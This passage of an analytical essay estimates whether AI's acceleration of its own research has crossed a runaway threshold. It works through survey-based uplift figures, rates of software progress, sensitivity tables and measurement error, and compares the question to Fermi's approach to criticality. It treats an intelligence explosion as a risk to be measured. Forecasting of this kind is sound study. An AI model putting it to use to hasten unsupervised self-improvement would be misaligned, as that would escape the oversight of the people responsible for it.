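| US economy | Bloom and his co-authors | productivity and research spending, 1948–2014 | 0.32 | not given here |
| US economy | Erdil and colleagues | the same data | 0.25 | standard error 0.056, if λ is positive |
| Stockfish | Erdil and colleagues | 255 efficiency measurements and daily test counts | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
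| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | one growth rate and author counts | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | one growth rate and author counts | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | one growth rate and author counts | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | one growth rate and author counts | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) |
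| AI software, March 2025 | Forethought | judgement based on several fields | none | 0.5 to 2 |
| AI software, August 2025 | Forethought | computer vision estimate with five adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | one growth rate and paper counts | about 1.9 | above one (90%) |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power, 2022–2025 | 0.96 | none |

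## How strong is the feedback in 2026, with AI already doing part of the research?

Estimating G for 2026 requires knowing how much AI now adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September 2026, and their figures imply a G of about 0.56. At that value, AI speeds up its own development, but not enough to sustain an acceleration. The result depends heavily on one poll in which employees of a single AI company estimated how much AI helped them.

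### Three terms and their product

The calibration multiplies r by the two factors of η, which measure how strongly AI capabilities respond to better software and how strongly research effort responds to better capabilities.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r with the ratio method. They assume that software efficiency, research staff and experimental compute all triple every year. Because both inputs grow at the same rate, their shares of spending don't affect the result, and r is ln 3 / ln 3, or exactly 1. The compute used to run AI researchers has recently grown much faster, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what labs spend on it and assume it is still a small share of total spending.

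The figure of 6.5 given earlier measures how strongly capabilities respond to software. It comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computing power used to train them. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same number.

With r at 1, G exceeds one if the remaining term exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point would then have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching models would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

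Nobody has measured how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is 9 per cent per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. At the threshold, the same 16 points would have multiplied research effort by almost twelve.

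The product below is a calculation from their figures:

G = 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

In the Jones model, a G of 0.56 means AI's contribution offsets a little over half of the drag from ideas getting harder to find. If labs stopped adding people and chips, progress would still slow with each doubling of software efficiency, but by less than half as much as it would without AI.

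In a July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain of the link from AI capabilities to research, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Where the factor of four comes from

Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on AI's role in its own research, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, as with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway. Anthropic's April safety report on the model, its system card, gives a geometric mean of about four and notes that the answers varied widely. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because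 many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

A broader survey found smaller gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. For speed, the median was 3 times. The sample may not be representative, because METR recruited people through its own contacts, GitHub and social media, and only about 2 per cent of those it emailed replied. Most respondents worked outside the leading AI companies, so the survey doesn't refute Anthropic's figure. But METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how inaccurate such estimates had been before.

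In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without, Fortune reported. The developers expected the tools to speed them up, but the tools slowed them down. METR says that people in the trial overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Today's models are far better, so the trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it remains the best evidence on how far people misjudge their own gains.

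METR's developer trials have become difficult to repeat. In a February update, METR (2026) reported selection problems, which it hopes to reduce with shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps higher pay. Trials may also become more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks people must do without it take comparatively longer.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical of the poll. This blog post estimates how much faster every employee would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to make up for losing AI altogether. Its best guess for Anthropic is about 1.55 times. This too is a guess, by the post's own account, but the question is better than the poll's because it covers the whole job.

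The calibration also combines figures from two different models. The fourfold gain is for Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8 on the index, the gain should be spread over more points, and the response per point is below 9 per cent.

### Faster tasks and more research

Even if the fourfold gain on tasks were accurate, it would not amount to a fourfold gain in research effort. One reason is that researchers do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, including some that add little value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the dashboard matters little to the project, and without AI the researcher might not have bothered.

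Other parts of the job may not speed up either. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes only that part eight times as fast. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56 of a week, so the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much. Code review already limits Anthropic in this way, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

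Research judgement is harder to speed up than coding. In a separate survey of 18 Anthropic employees, only one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. They said its weaknesses included managing vague, week-long tasks, checking its own work and choosing what was worth doing. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff credited the model with major research contributions of its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. For some of the apparent discoveries, the model had competently carried out a person's plan.

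Finally, research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Redwood Research treats research effort as a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. Four times as much labour then produces 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as much research. This lowers the gain per ECI point from 9 per cent to about 5 per cent, or to about 3 per cent with the higher compute share that Ho and Whitfill use. Both figures would be too low if better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

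Anthropic's own estimate of this discount is much larger. It estimates that the fourfold uplift makes overall AI progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about fortyfold. If progress follows a simple power law in uplift, the exponent is only about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by about 30 per cent. Redwood Research thinks an uplift of about five would be enough to double the pace, even after allowing for the third of progress it attributes to larger training runs. Anthropic doesn't explain how it derived its figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it has better data or just means something vaguer by "uplift".

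Cunningham and colleagues know that fourfold is very likely too high, but they assume it to show that even then the average response falls short of 15 per cent. For the whole period since early 2025, 0.56 is therefore closer to an upper estimate than a central one.

Their paper also gives a second way to estimate the weakest term, without surveys. If labs spend their research budgets efficiently, the response of research effort to capabilities equals γ, the exchange rate between ability and numbers, times the share of spending that goes on running AI researchers. With γ at 0.3, the top of its range, labs would have to spend just over half of their research budgets on running AI researchers for G to reach one. With γ at 0.15, the bottom, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. If the share were 10 per cent, each ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. This is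 only a rough check, because the actual share is not public and the estimate of γ is old, but it also suggests that 9 per cent is too high as an average.

### Why an average can hide a stronger response today

Whether the feedback exceeds the threshold depends on how much the next ECI point adds to research effort, which may differ from the average over the last 16. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first 12 points multiplied research effort by 1.6 and the last four by 2.5. The total would still be fourfold and the average 9 per cent per point, but each of the first 12 points would have added about 4 per cent and each of the last four about 26 per cent, well above the threshold.

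Some rise of this kind is likely. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which produced models that could hardly help a researcher at all. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. (Another copy of Claude judged the successes.)

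Anthropic's test of research judgement shows that models are improving, but not that their judgement is better than a researcher's. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session astray, and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues list this result among the best evidence for acceleration, but the selection favoured the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

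METR's survey gives no sign that the gains are growing faster. In answer to identically worded questions, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. That is a rise of about 54 per cent in the first year and an expected 25 per cent in the second. These figures rely on memories and forecasts, and respondents may not foresee another jump like the one they have just experienced.

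### What laboratories report about automation

Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used internal documents and messages to estimate that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work was at AL5.

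The index's rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months does not measure G, because the index tracks who does the work and G depends on how much more research gets done. Suppose that people at a lab complete 100 pieces of work a week, and agents then take on 35 more that nobody would have bothered with. AI now leads 26 per cent of the work, whatever the extra pieces are worth. If they are worth little, research effort has hardly changed, but if they are as valuable as the rest, it has risen by 35 per cent.

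A low score would not rule out a strong feedback loop either, since a lab could speed up greatly while people still led all the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes a similar criticism of an earlier Anthropic risk report, whose argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

In a July 2026 post that Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, which means running models that write code for its own staff, had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have started at 1 per cent or less. A hundredfold rise could be from 0.01 to 1 per cent, which by the budget calculation above would leave OpenAI far below the threshold, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which might bring it close.

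Cunningham and colleagues take the hundredfold rise as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. This is reasonable, since the same chips could have run experiments instead. But the rise is in an input to research, and it doesn't show how much that input produced. For a given rate of software progress, faster growth in inputs also implies a lower r. If research effort grew faster than threefold a year in 2026 and software progress did not keep up, r was below one. The calibration leaves this out, partly because its figure for software progress comes from a study published in 2024, before the surge in coding agents.

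### Early gains that run out

All of these calculations treat software efficiency as a single number, whether gains come from small adjustments or deep ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that the difference matters. Their model treats improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while AI agents pick faster and more cheaply but can only reach a certain height.

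Let h be the share of apples within the agents' reach, and let p and q be the rates at which a unit of spending on people and on agents finds apples. After spending H on people and M on agents, the share of apples left is:

h e^(−pH − qM) + (1 − h) e^(−pH)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can. For illustration, take a tree with 100 apples, 40 of them within the agents' reach, and agents that pick ten times as fast per unit of spending (p = 0.1, q = 1):

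| Spent on agents | Low apples left | High apples left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| 2 | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 | 62 |

Agents pick 25 apples with the first unit of spending but only about 3 with the third. People pick about 10 per cent of the remaining apples with each unit, so the lab should switch back to people after spending about 1.8 units on agents. Progress then continues at the same proportional rate as before the agents arrived, so the agents have produced a one-time jump rather than a lasting acceleration. One agent may be worth a week of a person's work, but two are worth less than two weeks because running the same agents again adds little.

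Results from a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible are consistent with this. Since May 2024, participants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new optimisation method devised by people, cut it by 21 per cent in one step. Two of the contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, by replacing slow code with faster library calls and by merging two operations. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a one per cent speed-up in the contest takes people about 16 hours of work, so the two AI contributions together were worth about 34 hours. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain. For agents more generally in March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty's estimates range from about a week to about a month of professional work.

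If the model is right, surveys taken soon after a release overstate the lasting gain, because staff are still working through the improvements that the release has just made possible. The effect may be hard to see, because labs release new AI systems so often that many small jumps can look like smooth progress.

Improvement can still sustain itself in this model if better agents reach higher branches and find enough apples there. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's reach by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. Explosive growth requires each doubling of the time horizon to produce more than one doubling in the next generation of models. This condition is closer to k than G is, because it compares one generation directly with the next.

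Whether it holds depends on how many of the remaining improvements are shallow. Anthropic argues that most are. It says that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which is work Claude does well. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest otherwise, since two deep changes made up most of the gain they could explain. But even a deep change may help the agents, because each human discovery opens up further improvements for them to find, an effect that Cunningham and Shetty note but leave out of their model.

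## How large are the errors, and where do they come from?

The loop gain of 0.56 in the last section depends on the figures that Cunningham and colleagues chose. Other published figures give values from about 0.05 to 1.2. The estimates contain three kinds of error. Sampling error comes from chance in a limited set of data. Measurement error comes from wrong figures for software efficiency or research effort. Model error occurs when the Jones law, or the shortcut people use to fit it, misdescribes how research becomes progress. The ranges given with estimates of r mostly reflect sampling error, which is probably the smallest of the three.

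### Sampling error in the chess data

Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 0.825, before rounding, for the chess program Stockfish, which has the best records. The standard error is 0.15, so the estimate is about 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of one. If the true value were exactly one and the errors followed a bell curve, an estimate this low or lower would occur about one time in eight. A 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 1.12.

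More data would reduce the error only slowly, because a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. The Stockfish estimate would need almost three times its present 255 measurements before a 95 per cent interval around 0.825 excluded 1, which would take about another twenty years at the past rate. Even the best data do not show whether chess software is above or below the threshold. For language models, more data of the same sort would not remove most of the error.

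### How fast is AI software improving?

Nobody observes software efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from the scores of AI models and the computing power used to train them, much as economists infer a country's productivity from its output, labour and capital. Such inferences can be badly wrong. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of China's productivity growth after 1978, one of 3.6 per cent a year and the other close to zero. The estimates differ because they start from different figures for Chinese GDP.

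For AI, published rates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year or more. The lowest come from small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which covered only pre-training, the main phase in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Cunningham and colleagues cite two rates from this work, 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. A revised version of the paper lowers the second rate to about 2.1-fold.

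Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also studied pre-training, but they fitted a statistical model to published results and found that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker made another statistical estimate in 2025 for a forecast of AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimate as 3.5-fold a year for all of training, while Anson Ho reports it as threefold, mostly for pre-training, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI.

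Ho's post also lists an Epoch AI estimate from December 2025 of about sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across different families of models. His own best guess is tenfold for all of training, including post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. He gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50, and adds that his answer might change from day to day.

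If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, r is the logarithm of the yearly improvement divided by the logarithm of three:

| Estimate | Part of training | Yearly improvement | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | pre-training | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | pre-training | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | pre-training | 3-fold | 1.0 |
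| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | mostly pre-training | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Anson Ho, February 2026 | all training | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Some of this spread comes from the rates measuring different things rather than from error. A rate for all of training should be higher than one for pre-training if post-training is also improving. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cover only the innovations they tested and a few from other studies, while the statistical estimates count everything that raised scores, including better training data. The higher rate for the largest models also includes gains that grow with scale, which labs could not keep getting on fixed hardware.

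Gundlach and colleagues use a sequence of transformers to show how much the choice of comparison matters. The transformers all share one design, a mixture of experts, and differ only in that each is trained with more computing power than the last, so no new invention is involved. Compared with the LSTM, an older type of network, their efficiency seems to grow by 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. With effort tripling each year, r would be 0.44 by the first comparison and 0 by the second.

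Some error also comes from how the estimates are made. One common method picks a level of performance and tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Few models perform at any given level, so one unusual pair can distort the trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a 240-million-fold improvement in a year.

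Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which Anson Ho now calls clearly false. Whitfill argues that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimated one. In that case r would be 0.11, well below every value in the table.

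Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes progress look too fast. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute that trained the teacher, so the whole saving counts as better software. Developers who tune their models to do well on benchmarks also inflate the measured rate of progress. Most of the estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, which makes progress look too slow, because companies publish little about how much compute post-training uses.

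Simple comparisons support an improvement of several times a year, but nothing more precise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. From this, Ho derives an improvement of two to five times a year, which corresponds to an r between 0.63 and 1.5. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is about 2.5-fold a year, or an r of 0.85.

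Ho argues that replacing the usual threefold rate with a tenfold one should raise estimates of r several-fold, but by the ratio method it only about doubles them. He also thinks existing models count progress from larger training runs as researchers' work. On balance, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before looking into the evidence.

### Whose research effort counts?

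Calculating r also requires the growth rate of research effort. The uncertainty in this rate is fairly small for a single laboratory's own inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite annual growth by a factor of two to three for staff at leading companies and 3.3 for the world's stock of AI chips. If compute has a weight of 0.67 and software efficiency triples each year, these figures give an r between 0.95 and 1.07.

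A larger error comes from leaving out other people's research. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers and came from computer vision research. A count of papers on language leaves out that work, and so does a count of OpenAI's employees. Universities have probably added people and chips more slowly than companies, so counting only the company probably overstates how fast research effort grew and makes the estimate of r too low.

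As an invented example, suppose half of the useful research happens outside a laboratory and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the laboratory's own research triples each year. Total effort then grows at a continuous rate of about 0.68 instead of 1.1, so r is 1.6 instead of 1. The correction would be smaller if outside ideas mattered less, which is plausible because few outsiders can test ideas on very large models.

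Other mistakes have the opposite effect. Counts of papers or authors leave out the computing power used for experiments, which has grown faster than the number of people. Most calculations also leave out what companies pay for training data. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If that spending has grown faster than other research inputs, total research effort has grown faster than the calculations assume.

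Using total spending instead would capture all of these inputs, but spending can rise because research gets more expensive as well as because more of it is done. Cunningham and colleagues know of no suitable price index for AI research, where computing gets cheaper every year and wages don't. Dividing spending by researchers' wages, as Bloom and his co-authors did for the American economy, corrects for rising pay but not for changes in the quality of researchers. If a laboratory's newest hires are less productive than its existing staff, research effort grows more slowly than the corrected figure.

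| Mistake | Effect on r |
|---|---|
| leaving out slower-growing research at universities and in other fields | too low |
| counting papers or people but not experimental compute | too high |
| leaving out fast-growing spending on data | too high |
| treating higher pay as more research | too low |
| assuming that new researchers are as productive as existing ones | too low |

These biases partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much, so a broader count is not necessarily better. It removes the bias from spillovers but may add many people whose work is unrelated to language models.

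### What the errors do to the loop gain

The loop gain also depends on how much AI has increased research effort. The previous section used a factor of four, from the poll of Anthropic's research staff. The median answers in METR's broader survey were between 1.4 and 2. The table below combines these three figures with the rival rates of software progress and leaves the rest of the calculation as it was:

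G = r × (ln(uplift) / 16) × 6.5

| Yearly improvement in software | r | G with an uplift of 1.4 | G with an uplift of 2 | G with an uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

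This sensitivity calculation shows how much the result changes when one published figure replaces another. It isn't a confidence interval and doesn't show how probable any result is. Only one of the 18 results exceeds one, but that doesn't mean the true value has a 1-in-18 chance of exceeding one.

The rate of software progress affects G slightly more than the uplift does. Going from the lowest rate to the highest multiplies G by 5.7, while going from the lowest uplift to the highest multiplies it by 4.1. With a fourfold uplift, G reaches one if software improves sevenfold a year, but a twofold uplift would require about fiftyfold a year, which is the top of Ho's 80 per cent range.

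The one result above the threshold is doubtful because it needs both the fourfold uplift, which is very likely too high, and a tenfold yearly improvement in software. That rate is hard to reconcile with the 16-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. If a doubling of training compute or software efficiency adds 4.5 points, the gain equals about a twelvefold increase in the two combined. Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a tenfold yearly improvement in software would account for almost all of the gain and leave almost none to larger training runs. This is only a rough check on two models from one company, and Ho observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

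G could also lie outside the table's range. Redwood Research's allowance for experimental compute would reduce the highest result from 1.18 to about 0.65. But the table spreads the uplift evenly over 16 points. If the latest point instead raised research effort by 26 per cent, as in the previous section's invented example, G would be about 1.5 even if software efficiency only tripled each year.

### When the two growth rates are out of balance

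Every r in these tables comes from dividing one growth rate by another, which assumes that the field is on a balanced growth path. The Jones law shows how large the error is when it isn't. Write x for the yearly proportional change in g, the growth rate of software efficiency. Rearranging the law gives:

measured ratio = r × (1 − x / (λ × growth rate of E))

The ratio equals r only if x is zero. It is too high when progress is slowing (x is negative) and too low when progress is speeding up. The error is small when λ or the growth of effort is large.

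This explains the misleading ratio for chess. With the values of λ and β that Erdil and colleagues fitted to the data, and with testing and efficiency growing at their average rates, progress in Stockfish should have been slowing by about 17 per cent a year. Under the formula, that slowdown makes the ratio 2.9 times the true r, or 2.4 instead of 0.83. An estimate from the two growth rates alone would have put chess software far above the threshold.

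For AI, even a change in g too small to notice would make the measured ratio differ substantially from the true r. Suppose that λ is 0.5, effort triples each year and the measured ratio is 1. If g is rising by 20 per cent a year, the true r is about 1.6, and if g is falling by 20 per cent a year, it is about 0.7. A 20 per cent rise in g only means going from a threefold improvement one year to a 3.7-fold improvement the next, and published estimates of g differ by much more than that.

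Cunningham and colleagues think the balanced path is a reasonable assumption for the past, because algorithms have improved fairly steadily, but they don't expect it to hold once AI feedback becomes strong. The ratio method is therefore least reliable in that later period, when a correct value of r would matter most.

### Does measured effort explain progress at all?

Before using a measure of research effort to make predictions, researchers should check that a model that includes it fits the record of progress clearly better than a model in which λ is zero and progress depends only on time. Erdil and colleagues report that often none of the available measures passes this test.

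In the data on the American economy, for example, a fit as good as the one found would still turn up about 13 per cent of the time if research effort had no effect, which is too often to rule out chance. For Stockfish, where the number of tests is the measure of effort, the chance is only 0.4 per cent. The weaker result for the economy may be due to using the wrong data for research effort, and hardly shows that research there is useless. If the data are wrong, the r estimated from them has no clear meaning.

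The test needs at least four measurements of efficiency at different dates, and more if progress is irregular, so it can't be used on estimates for language models that rest on one average growth rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also obtained the threefold rate in the calibration from a model in which software improves with time alone. Dividing their rate by the growth of research effort assumes that the effort caused the improvement, which they neither assumed nor tested.

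Even when the model fits well, its estimate of λ can be wrong, because progress may also influence effort. Stockfish's volunteers might run more tests when they see a promising line of work. Progress and testing would then rise together even if the extra tests achieved little, and the estimate would be too high. If volunteers worked harder whenever progress stalled, it would be too low. Economists usually deal with this by looking for something that affects progress only by changing effort, such as a donation of servers made for unrelated reasons. Erdil and colleagues looked for something like this for Stockfish and found nothing suitable.

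Erdil and colleagues' result also depends on how they model luck. In one version of the Jones law, each unit of research effort has its own good or bad luck, so luck averages out when many people are working. In another, everyone who works at the same time shares the same luck. The equations look almost identical, but Erdil and colleagues report that they give substantially different values of λ, β and r. The standard error of 0.15 for Stockfish is calculated under one version, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which version is right.

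### From past growth to a thousandfold jump

The data come from fields where effort grew gradually. Testing of Stockfish grew by 23 per cent a year, and American research effort took 66 years to grow about thirtyfold. An automated laboratory might increase its research effort a thousandfold almost at once.

Over such a distance, small errors in λ become large errors in the predicted speed of progress. With the Stockfish value of 0.39, a thousand times the effort makes progress about 15 times as fast. The figure is 9 if λ is one standard error lower and 26 if it is one standard error higher. All three figures depend on λ staying the same over the whole thousandfold increase, which nobody has observed in any of these fields.

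Evidence on software progress has the same weakness. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 arithmetic operations, and those with the LSTM used fewer than 10^17. Their estimates for the largest models apply to training runs of more than 10^22. They also warn that they may not have tuned the LSTM as well as possible. Better settings could narrow the gap between the LSTM and the transformer, and so lower their estimate of progress at large scale.

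λ is more likely to fall than to rise with such a jump in effort, because of the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes. If λ fell to half its present value while β stayed the same, r would also halve, and a field that had started at 1.5 would end up at 0.75. Past data can't show where such a limit lies if effort never grew fast enough to reach it.

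## Can closeness to the threshold be measured from below it?

Physicists can measure how close a pile is to the threshold before it gets there. Fermi used such measurements to predict which layer would bring the Chicago pile to the threshold. The growth model used so far has a corresponding formula for AI research, but its estimates are much less reliable, because research would take years to settle after a change in the loop gain, G, and staff, chips and tests keep changing in the meantime. The record since 2024 makes it unlikely that G has been near one for two years or more, but we can't tell from it whether G passed one within the past year.

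### How a subcritical pile shows its distance from the threshold

Suppose that a source releases 100 neutrons into a pile in every generation, and that k is 0.9. At any moment the pile holds the newest 100, 90 offspring of the previous batch, 81 grandchildren of the batch before that, and so on. The sum is 100/(1 − 0.9), or 1,000 neutrons. In general, with S for the number from the source, the level settles at:

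N = S/(1 − k)

*Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook, calls this effect subcritical multiplication. Halving the distance to the threshold doubles the neutron level. In an example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*, raising k from 0.9901 to 0.9950 increases the detector's count from 42 to 83 a second.

The count itself is awkward to extrapolate because it shoots up near the threshold. Its inverse falls towards zero, often in something close to a straight line. Operators therefore divide a reference count, taken before they start, by the current count, and plot the result. DOE gives these readings for a reactor from which an operator is withdrawing a control rod:

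| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Reference count ÷ current count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.10 |

A line through the last column reaches zero at about 13 inches. Early readings give a less accurate estimate. At two inches the count was 55, and a line through only the first two readings would have put the threshold at 22 inches. Such an overestimate is dangerous because an experimenter relying on it could cross the real threshold without expecting to.

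The method also requires the strength of the source, the efficiency of the detector and the detector's view of the pile to stay the same between readings (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021, *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*). All three conditions are a problem for AI research.

### The small piles of 1941 and 1942

Before physicists could track a pile's approach to the threshold, they had to know whether any pile of uranium and graphite could reach it. They didn't have enough material for a full-sized pile, so they built small ones and used them to calculate what k would be in an infinite lattice of the same design, where no neutrons could leak out.

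They put a neutron source at the bottom of the pile and measured the neutron level at several heights. The level falls exponentially with height, and it falls more slowly if the uranium produces more neutrons than the materials absorb. For a tall pile with a square base:

k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

Here a is the side of the base, b is the height over which the level falls by a factor of 2.718, and L measures how far a neutron travels between its release and its absorption. Fermi's declassified account of the Chicago pile, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), gives the figures for one small pile, number 18. Its a was 256.9 cm, its L² was 712 cm² and its b was 62.74 cm, which gives a k of 1.032. If k had been exactly one, b would have been 57.8 cm, so the finding that k was above one depended on a difference of about five centimetres in b.

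The first lattice, at Columbia University in 1941, was a graphite cube about eight feet on a side with seven tons of uranium oxide in iron containers. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Fermi reported a multiplication factor, k, of about 0.87 that autumn. Everyone agreed that purer materials would raise k, but nobody could be certain that it would ever exceed one.

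| Date | Materials | k for an infinite lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | impure oxide in iron containers | 0.87 |
| Early 1942 | oxide pressed into the graphite, without containers | 0.918 |
| May 1942 | purer oxide | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | pile 9, with highly purified oxide | 1.007 |
| Autumn 1942 | pile 18, oxide in ordinary purified graphite | 1.032 |
| Autumn 1942 | pile 27, the same oxide in better graphite | 1.039 |
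| Autumn 1942 | pile 29, uranium metal in the best graphite | 1.07 |

None of these piles could sustain a chain reaction, because they were small and leaked too many neutrons. Yet by July 1942 the physicists knew that a large enough pile could, because they had measured the property that determined this without needing to sustain a chain reaction.

Measurements on the small piles slightly underestimated k. After the start-up, Fermi worked backwards from the size at which the Chicago pile had become critical and got an average k of about 1.054 for its lattices. The earlier measurements were 0.003 or 0.004 too low, which corresponds to a critical radius about 3 per cent too large.

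### Counting down the layers

The second method replaced the first once construction began. Neutrons that the uranium emitted spontaneously served as the source. Every night the crew left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it.

Fermi plotted R²/A, where A is this activity and R is the pile's effective radius. He didn't plot 1/A because the source grew with the pile. Each new layer added uranium and let fewer of the neutrons at the centre escape. Even in a lattice whose k would be exactly one at infinite size, A would rise in proportion to R², so R²/A would stay constant. In a lattice with a higher k, R²/A would fall to zero as the pile approached the threshold.

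The first three columns below come from Fermi's report. The last column, calculated from them, shows where a straight line through the reading in that row and the one above it would reach zero.

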